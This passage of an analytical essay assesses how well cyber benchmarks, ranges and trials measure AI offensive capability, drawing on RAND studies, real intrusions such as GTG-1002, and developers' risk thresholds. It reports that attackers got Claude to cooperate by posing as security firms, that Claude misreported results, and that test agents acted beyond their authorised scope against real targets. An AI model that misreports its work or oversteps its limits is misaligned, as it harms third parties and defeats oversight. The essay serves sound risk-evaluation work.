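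If a model's ability to answer security questions had improved by as much, GPT-4o's score of 88.9% would have become 98% (log-odds of about 2.1, plus 1.8, gives 3.9), which is as high as CyberMetric's faulty questions allow. An almost sixfold increase in completed steps would therefore have appeared as a gain of nine points at most, and the score could not have risen further to reflect the first completion of The Last Ones or the solution of Zero Energy.

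This calculation assumes that both tests measure the same ability, the assumption most favourable to the knowledge benchmark. If planning and recovery improved faster than knowledge, the benchmark would have missed even more of the progress. AISI did not publish knowledge scores beside its range results, so readers cannot tell from those results how much of the progress a harder set of questions would have captured.

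The ranges have also saturated, though later than the knowledge benchmarks. The Last Ones distinguished well between models for about 18 months of releases, and two of the first three models tested on Zero Energy got a perfect score. Even when models reach the maximum score on a range, they can still be compared on time, tokens and cost. These measures separated GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra when completion rates could not. Multiple-choice tests have no obvious equivalent, since answering correctly in half the time does not make a model much more of a threat.

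## Novices, agents and real intrusions

A person can use a model's security knowledge even when the model can't carry out an attack itself. If knowledge benchmarks predict any kind of offensive potential well, it should be how much a model can help a person, because the person can supply the planning and recovery that the questions don't test.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to measure this uplift in people below the level of expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains,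 each a series of linked questions, and the researchers compared how many people in each group finished a chain and how long they took.

Access to AI generally had no statistically significant effect on chain completion at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for participants with a technical background.

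This trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its insignificant result is not evidence that AI had no effect. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 40 of them, and the difference in success rates between two groups of that size has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. An 18-point gain is then only about 1.6 standard errors. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would take roughly 120 novices per group. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so those results can't show whether AI brought people closer to success.

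Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. The earlier distinction between knowing what a step requires (k) and carrying it out correctly (e) suggests another reason. Suppose that a chatbot improves a novice's knowledge but leaves the execution to the novice, while an agent does both. With made-up values for an attack of ten steps, the chances of success would be:

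| | k | e | First step | All ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | 48% | Less than 0.1% |
| Novice with a chatbot | 0.95 | 0.80 | 76% | 6% |
| Agent | 0.95 | 0.98 | 93% | 49% |

The chatbot adds 28 points on the first step but only 6 on the whole attack, and a trial of this size would probably not detect a 6-point difference. Real chatbots also help people fix mistakes, so the real contrast is smaller than the table shows.

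Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because the participants who finished with AI may not be comparable to those who finished without it. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they probably took longer than the others, which would make the gain in speed look smaller.

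Refusals lowered the uplift by an unknown amount. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on, which is the right measure for ordinary users of these services but less informative about someone with an open-weight model.

A prediction of large uplift based on knowledge scores would have been wrong. GPT-5 answers about nine in ten CyberMetric questions correctly, but access to it and similar models did not help most participants complete a difficult attack.

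### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had had eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only slightly, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

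This is a dramatic change, but it has more than one possible cause. The two studies cover only two of the four combinations of model and use:

| | Chatbot helping a participant | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from 2025 | Almost nobody solved the harder challenges | Not tested |
| Models from early 2026 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

Running the 2025 models as agents would show how much the mode of use contributed. Other results suggest it contributed a good deal. GPT-5 solved 60% of the practice machines when Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran it as an agent, and Irregular cites a top score of 82% on Cybench by November 2025, while RAND's trial was still under way. But models had also improved quickly, and a 2026 chatbot would probably have given better help than a 2025 one.

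RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, and they knew that the challenges had solutions. A novice would need to install the software, notice when the agent got stuck and avoid giving it bad advice. These are small obstacles compared with learning to hack, so Sperisen and colleagues are probably right that many novices could now get the same results. However, they did not test any novices. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which made its run faster and cheaper.

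The challenges were CTFs with passive targets, which are very different from a company network. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Opus 4.6 completed only half of the steps on average. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

### People working with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people and an agent working together to attack a whole network. They recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, in which only an outer zone was reachable from the internet. The researchers also let the same agent work alone.

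Experts scored each confirmed weakness from 1 to 8 points according to its severity:

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Runs that went outside the authorised scope | 2 | 15 | 1 |

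The agent helped many more people get past the outer zone: 13 of 20 did so with it, compared with 3 of 20 without it. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and it is far clearer than any effect in RAND's trial. However, these participants were presumably more skilled than RAND's novices, since all 40 gained a foothold in the outer zone. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

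The agent alone scored higher than the average person with an agent but never left the outer zone. Counting separate findings would have made it look like the better attacker, even though it failed at the part of the task where one stage had to lead to the next. Yu and colleagues infer that people and models together can make progress that neither finds easy alone. That may be true, but one run is weak evidence for it, because an agent with the same 65% chance of getting inside as the assisted participants would still fail in about one run in three.

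The logs record 1,131 interventions by participants, and in nearly half of these the participant told the agent what to do next. After such an instruction, the agent switched to a different line of attack 39% of the time. The largest share of interventions came after the break-in, when the participant was trying to extend the attack. People seem to have supplied this fairly small model with part of the strategy that agents often lack in practical tests.

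Results from a competition on the Hack The Box platform agree with RAND's tentative finding that AI helps weaker hackers more. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Nobody assigned AI to teams at random, so they may have differed in other ways. The ratio also tends to be smaller among strong teams simply because they already solve many of the challenges.

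### GTG-1002

Intrusions against real organisations offer a check on these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

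People chose the targets and got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. The model explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At a few points, people reviewed its findings and decided whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

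The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work without accounting for its difficulty. A person who spends five minutes deciding which of ten leads to follow may determine whether the attack succeeds. The group had also built software that split the attack into small tasks, tracked its progress and moved it from one phase to the next. This scaffold therefore handled some of the planning and memory, much as the scaffold did in the Incalmo experiments.

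Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a long attack, a false success can be worse than an ordinary failure, because an agent that has recorded a bad password as working may stop looking for another.

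Irregular read the case as evidence that a model could make a skilled team faster and more effective, but not that it could run a campaign alone. That seems right, because the people and their software contributed so much. Still, the campaign took place at least half a year before any model completed AISI's simulated corporate network, so tests of unaided agents in 2025 would have underestimated what a competent group could do with a model.

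The account is limited because it comes from a single company, Anthropic, which could see only the use of its own models. Anthropic may not know what else the group did, or how it would have fared without AI. "A handful" of about 30 targets suggests a success rate of roughly 15%, but nobody outside the group knows how many targets it tried by other means.

### A low-skilled attacker in 2026

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the best-documented case from that year. A Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently seeking money, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February. The attacker had accidentally exposed attack plans, notes and program code on a server that anyone could read, where Amazon's security staff found them. The case is useful because these files record the attacker's failures as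 well as the successes.

The break-ins required little skill because they relied on weak passwords rather than flaws in the firewalls' software. The attacker then entered some of the organisations' internal networks and in several cases obtained the complete database of account credentials. Amazon thinks the next step might have been ransomware.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, and once gave a model a full description of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it. Amazon judged that AI let the attacker operate at a scale that would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. The notes record targets with up-to-date software, closed connections and weaknesses that did not apply. The attacker moved on from well-protected networks to easier ones.

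According to AWS, the models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan and could not debug a failed attempt. This is close to what the k and e model predicts for a novice with a chatbot. The AI models supplied plenty of knowledge, but the attack stalled where someone had to interpret a failure and adapt. An agent that can do both itself would remove much of this obstacle, so the case is probably weak evidence of what the same attacker could do with the best models of December 2026.

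It also shows why a test network can be harder than a real target. An attacker who can choose among thousands of organisations only needs to find one with weak defences. The 600 firewalls don't establish a success rate, because the number of devices the attacker tried is unknown and some of the 600 belonged to the same organisation.

### Attacks described as autonomous

Later cases in 2026 seem to have involved less human direction, although the public evidence is thinner:

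- In July, the security company Sysdig reported that an AI agent had carried out a complete extortion operation. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) adds a correction from TechCrunch, which noted that a person had helped to set up the attack.
- In August, the Israeli company Dream described an attack on Taiwanese government systems by several cooperating agents. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), but the account of how autonomous the agents were comes from Dream.
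- In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run a fully automated attack. The tools were fast but left conspicuous traces, writes Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.
- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents the same month. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

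Three of these reports claim a "first" of some kind, which suggests that people disagree about how much human involvement an autonomous attack can include. The conspicuous traces in the Google case are consistent with the laboratory results, where models have improved much less at evading detection than at breaking in. But investigators are more likely to find attacks that leave traces, so this pattern may partly be a selection effect.

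A successful attack on a real network is strong evidence that such an attack is possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, argues that completing a test task likewise sets a lower bound on capability, but that it is unclear how far the capability carries over to other settings. In a real intrusion, the lower bound applies to the model, scaffold and people together. Crediting it to the model alone requires knowing what the people did.

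Incidents are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. Suppose that a fraction s of attacks succeed, and that a successful attack is m times as likely to become public as a failed one. The success rate among public cases is then

ms / (ms + 1 − s)

Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), one of the few reports to count attempts, says that hackers attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached over 100 companies, a success rate of roughly 8%. If successes were ten times as likely as failures to become public, a true rate of 8% would look like 47%. They would have to be 46 times as likely to produce the Swiss figure of four out of five, although with only five cases that figure could also reflect luck or easier targets. Public reports can also understate the success rate, since a victim may never notice a quiet success.

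A rise in reported incidents doesn't prove that models have become more capable. Attackers may be using them more, or investigators may have become better at recognising AI use. Anthropic's review of misuse of its models found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This is evidence of how attackers behave, but a more knowledgeable model, a better scaffold or a more skilled operator could each explain it.

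### Tests that reached outside systems

Testers at least know how many times they ran an agent. In several evaluations in 2026, agents acted on systems outside the test. Moyo (2026) reported this of OpenAI in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, and Anthropic (2026) reported it of its own models. AISI had such an incident in July. In 10 of 122 runs of one evaluation, an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting real-world harm.

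The figure of ten out of 122 does not estimate how often agents would do this elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look impossible to complete the task without going beyond its scope. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

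In response, AISI is adding finer internet access controls to its cyber ranges, introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and redesigning its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. It published an update on these security measures in October.

The changes may also affect the scores. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. If the new controls block something useful, a model will score lower, and AISI will have to separate that effect from a real difference in ability when comparing new results with old ones.

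## What the scores can support in a risk decision

These scores are usually used by a developer deciding whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. Failing a test helps rule out danger if a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed. Passing helps show that a model is dangerous if a harmless one would almost certainly have failed. Knowledge benchmarks are at best useful for ruling out danger.

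### A worked example

Suppose that a fifth of new models could carry out a serious multi-stage attack. Suppose also that 99% of these dangerous models pass a knowledge test, and that 90% of harmless models pass it too. All of these figures are invented. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Harmless | 720 | 80 | 800 |
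| All | 918 | 82 | 1,000 |

The probability that a model is dangerous, given its result, is then

P(dangerous | pass) = 198 / 918 ≈ 22%

P(dangerous | fail) = 2 / 82 ≈ 2%

A pass barely changes the initial 20% estimate that a model is dangerous, because harmless models pass almost as often as dangerous ones. A fail lowers that estimate by a factor of eight.

The reassurance from a fail depends on dangerous models almost never failing, which is doubtful for agents because they can look up what they don't know. The table shows how quickly this matters if harmless models still pass 90% of the time:

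| Dangerous models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 22% | 2% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

If 5% of dangerous models fail the test instead of 1%, a model that fails still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. If 10% of dangerous models fail, failing is no evidence that a model is safe. Testers could let models look things up during the test so that fewer dangerous ones fail, but harmless models would also pass more often, and the test would clear fewer of them.

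Whether a test result should change a decision depends on how the harm from a dangerous model compares with the burden of safeguards. Suppose the harm from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 20 times as great as the burden of adding them. The safeguards are then worth adding whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If that probability is 20% before the test, the developer should already use them, so a pass would not change the decision. A fail would justify leaving them out if it lowered the probability to 2%, but not if it lowered it only to 11%.

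A hard cyber range has the opposite strengths. If 40% of dangerous models complete it and 1% of harmless ones do, success raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 91%, but failure lowers it only to 13%. Dangerous models may fail because the scaffold is poor or the token budget is too small. If better elicitation let 95% of them succeed, failure would lower the probability to about 1%. Good elicitation is therefore most valuable when a developer wants to use a practical test to show that a model is safe.

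### Google DeepMind's cost framework

The example treats danger as a yes-or-no property. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, ask instead how much cheaper AI makes an attack. They work at Google DeepMind, and their method has four steps:

- Choose typical attacks. The team studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and picked seven types of attack to represent the threat.
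- Follow each attack from beginning to end and find its bottlenecks, the stages that cost the attacker most.
- Test whether a model can make those stages cheaper, for example by doing the work faster or more reliably.
- Combine the results into an estimate of how much the model reduces the cost of an attack.

To find the bottlenecks, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and the Equifax breach. The experts assumed a Google security specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. They estimated days of labour and direct expenses for each stage, and the team converted the labour into money at $500,000 a year. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it required at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

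| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the means of attack | 36% | 9 |
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final objective | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Setting up a control channel | 6% | 3 |
| Installing software | 3% | 2 |

If stage i accounts for a share wᵢ of the cost and AI reduces the cost of that stage by a fraction rᵢ, the total saving is

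saving = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇

Halving the cost of preparation would save 18% of the total, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%.

The average score on a question set is a poor guide to this saving because it weights each stage by the number of questions about it. In WMDP-Cyber, only 21 of the original 2,225 questions concern studying the target. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point, although that stage accounts for 19% of the cost in the survey. The benchmark's emphasis on preparation fits the survey much better.

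Changing the weights would not be enough, because a correct answer about a stage doesn't show how much labour the model would save there. To estimate rᵢ, testers have to watch the model do the work, or people do it with the model's help. Rodriguez and colleagues also think it is hard to write multiple-choice questions that resist memorisation and still reflect real attacks.

The survey's figures are rough. Removing one attack, SolarWinds, lowers the average cost of the final objective from $525,000 to $16,500. SmokeScreen estimates that attackers spend 80% of their time moving between machines, but in the survey everything after the break-in accounts for only about 27% of the cost. One reason may be that the survey covered exceptionally damaging attacks, some of which required expensive custom software. The kill chain also has no separate stage for moving between machines.

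The formula works best for attackers who could already carry out every stage. Even if their preparation were free, they would still face 64% of the cost. The same help could enable an attack by a novice who couldn't have prepared it however much they spent.

Average scores on practical tests can also hide important differences between attack stages. In the team's trial of the framework, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of 50 private challenges (22%), but its success rate ranged from 6% at exploiting weaknesses to 40% at avoiding detection and attribution. In Irregular's 2026 tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra did far better on software flaws than on evading detection. The challenges were different, but the comparison suggests that the stages where AI helps most can change within two years.

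### How developers use the tests

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that developers had published by January 2026. These mostly describe what a model could do or help someone to do, without giving a probability or a required test score. Many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" that developers can interpret in different ways. Magic, a smaller AI company, was more precise. One of its criteria was a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

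A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, even if it doesn't carry out the end-to-end attacks that AISI tested with Zero Energy. The January version of this condition explicitly referred to a model with tools, so a closed-book test can't show whether a model meets it.

On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had classified earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, as High. It based its decision about Astra on several days of internal tests and on expert judgement. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent,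 including during training.

OpenAI took these precautions without first proving that Astra was dangerous. This is reasonable when a mistake would do serious harm, as in the example where safeguards were worth having above a 5% probability. By December, the Zero Energy results had greatly strengthened the evidence for end-to-end attacks. The evidence on unknown flaws is more mixed, given Irregular's results on fully hardened products.

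Knowledge questions have a smaller role in Amazon's decisions. Its threshold is whether a model would enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* uses the questions to measure theoretical competence, alongside CTFs and tests by Amazon's own security staff. Nova Premier's better knowledge score did not block its release, because its CTF results had not improved.

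The security staff tried to get Nova Premier to develop malware that could avoid detection, and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that its guardrails worked well. Because Amazon runs the model on its own servers, this is useful evidence about the risk of release. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability to do these tasks, so the conclusion might not hold if someone got around the guardrails.

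In the biology part of the same evaluation, outside assessors called their findings "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing Amazon's threshold. Security knowledge scores can support at most the same kind of conclusion.

Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model would add little risk because the model did no better overall than other open models on the knowledge questions and practical tests. A knowledge benchmark is easier to use for this kind of comparison, because nobody has to decide which score is dangerous. But models with similar knowledge scores can differ greatly in applied capability. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with existing ones can let the accepted level of risk rise with every generation.

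Meta acknowledges that it didn't test the model in a realistic corporate network, although its framework is partly about taking over such a network. It also didn't retrain the model to remove its safety training, as a malicious user of an open-weight model could. The comparison with similar models is fair evidence that the release added little risk at the time, but much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could make the model do.

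### False comfort and false alarm

Critics say static tests give false comfort. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that testers measured only the most basic capabilities and were "very far away" from knowing what a model could do in a real environment. His company's agents had passed every public security benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells more realistic testing, so it has an interest in this argument, but the saturation of CyberMetric and Cybench supports it.

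In the worked example, readers are falsely reassured if they read too much into a fail. They can also be falsely reassured by a high score on a saturated test that is no higher than last year's, because the test can no longer measure improvement.

Defenders of question sets see them as a quick first screen. In September 2024, AISI described them as a common technique for assessing capabilities quickly. Jackson and colleagues think they are useful in early development, for tracking changes between versions and for detecting hazardous knowledge, but don't consider them sufficient evidence of an attacker's skill.

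How much a screen saves depends on how many models fail it. In the example, it would eliminate the more expensive test for 82 of 1,000 models and miss two dangerous ones. It would save more if most of the models were small and weak. For leading models it saves almost nothing, because all of them pass. A range run costs a few hundred dollars, which is little given the importance of the decision it informs, though building the range costs more.

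Critics make the opposite complaint about cyber ranges, that they exaggerate danger because no one defends the network. Reports from the field in autumn 2026 gave this view some support. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were discovering many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. We would expect more attacks if the best models could easily break into ordinary companies and attackers could use them freely.

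However, this is only weak evidence that the ranges are misleading. Martin wrote on 3 November, a week before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers also face safeguards on the leading models, need time to adopt new tools, and may go unnoticed. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, expected incidents to rise because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, not because it had invented new kinds of attack.

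### Turning scores into probabilities

Some of this disagreement is about quantities that a risk model could include explicitly. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities (nodes) with arrows showing which ones influence which others. Each node's probabilities depend on the values of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, an algorithm updates the probabilities throughout the network.

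A very small network shows how the lack of defenders could enter the calculation. Let m be the probability that a model can complete an attack on an undefended network, and d the probability that the target has defenders who respond in time. Suppose that a capable model succeeds 90% of the time without such defenders and 20% of the time with them, and that an incapable model never succeeds. Then

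P(success) = m × (0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × d)

With m = 0.95 and d = 0.5, the attack succeeds 52% of the time. If 90% of targets have responsive defenders, the figure falls to 26%. Raising m to 1 in the first case increases the success rate only from 52% to 55%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that once a model has reliably completed a range, it would be more useful to measure defenders next than to become more certain of the model's ability.

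A Bayesian network can also prevent double counting. Suppose that a model fails two knowledge tests like the one in the worked example. Treating the results as independent would lower the probability of danger from 20% to about 0.25%. But if both tests cover the same facts, the second adds almost no information, and the probability should be closer to 2%. The network can represent this overlap by making both scores depend on a single node for security knowledge.

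Measurements of real attacks are scarce, so many of the probabilities would have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate like a small set of observations. For example, an estimate of 30% with a weight of 20 observations counts as six successes in 20 attempts. If testers then observe eight successes in ten real attempts, the new estimate is (6 + 8) / (20 + 10), or 47%. The choice of weight matters, because with a weight of five observations the result would be 63%.

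The proposal is still far from giving a trustworthy risk estimate for multi-stage attacks. Its detailed case study is about phishing, where AI helps write deceptive messages. There is no large set of past AI catastrophes to check such a network against, and treating each stage as either a success or a failure ignores partial progress. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted incidents such as the GTG-1002 campaign from the data available beforehand. Even an accurate probability would not determine how much risk is acceptable, which they regard as a question for society.

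### The National Cyber Security Centre's response to Zero Energy

The NCSC had to advise organisations without such an estimate when it responded on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk assessment for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

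The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. The NCSC's assessment is sensible, given that the test had no defenders.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. An organisation that accepted a known weakness because exploiting it required rare skill may need to reconsider. The agency recommends disconnecting systems from the internet where possible, replacing old ones that nobody can update or monitor, and installing security updates within hours rather than days. Most of this advice is long-standing and also protects against human attackers, so organisations can justify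 following it without knowing exactly how likely an AI attack is.
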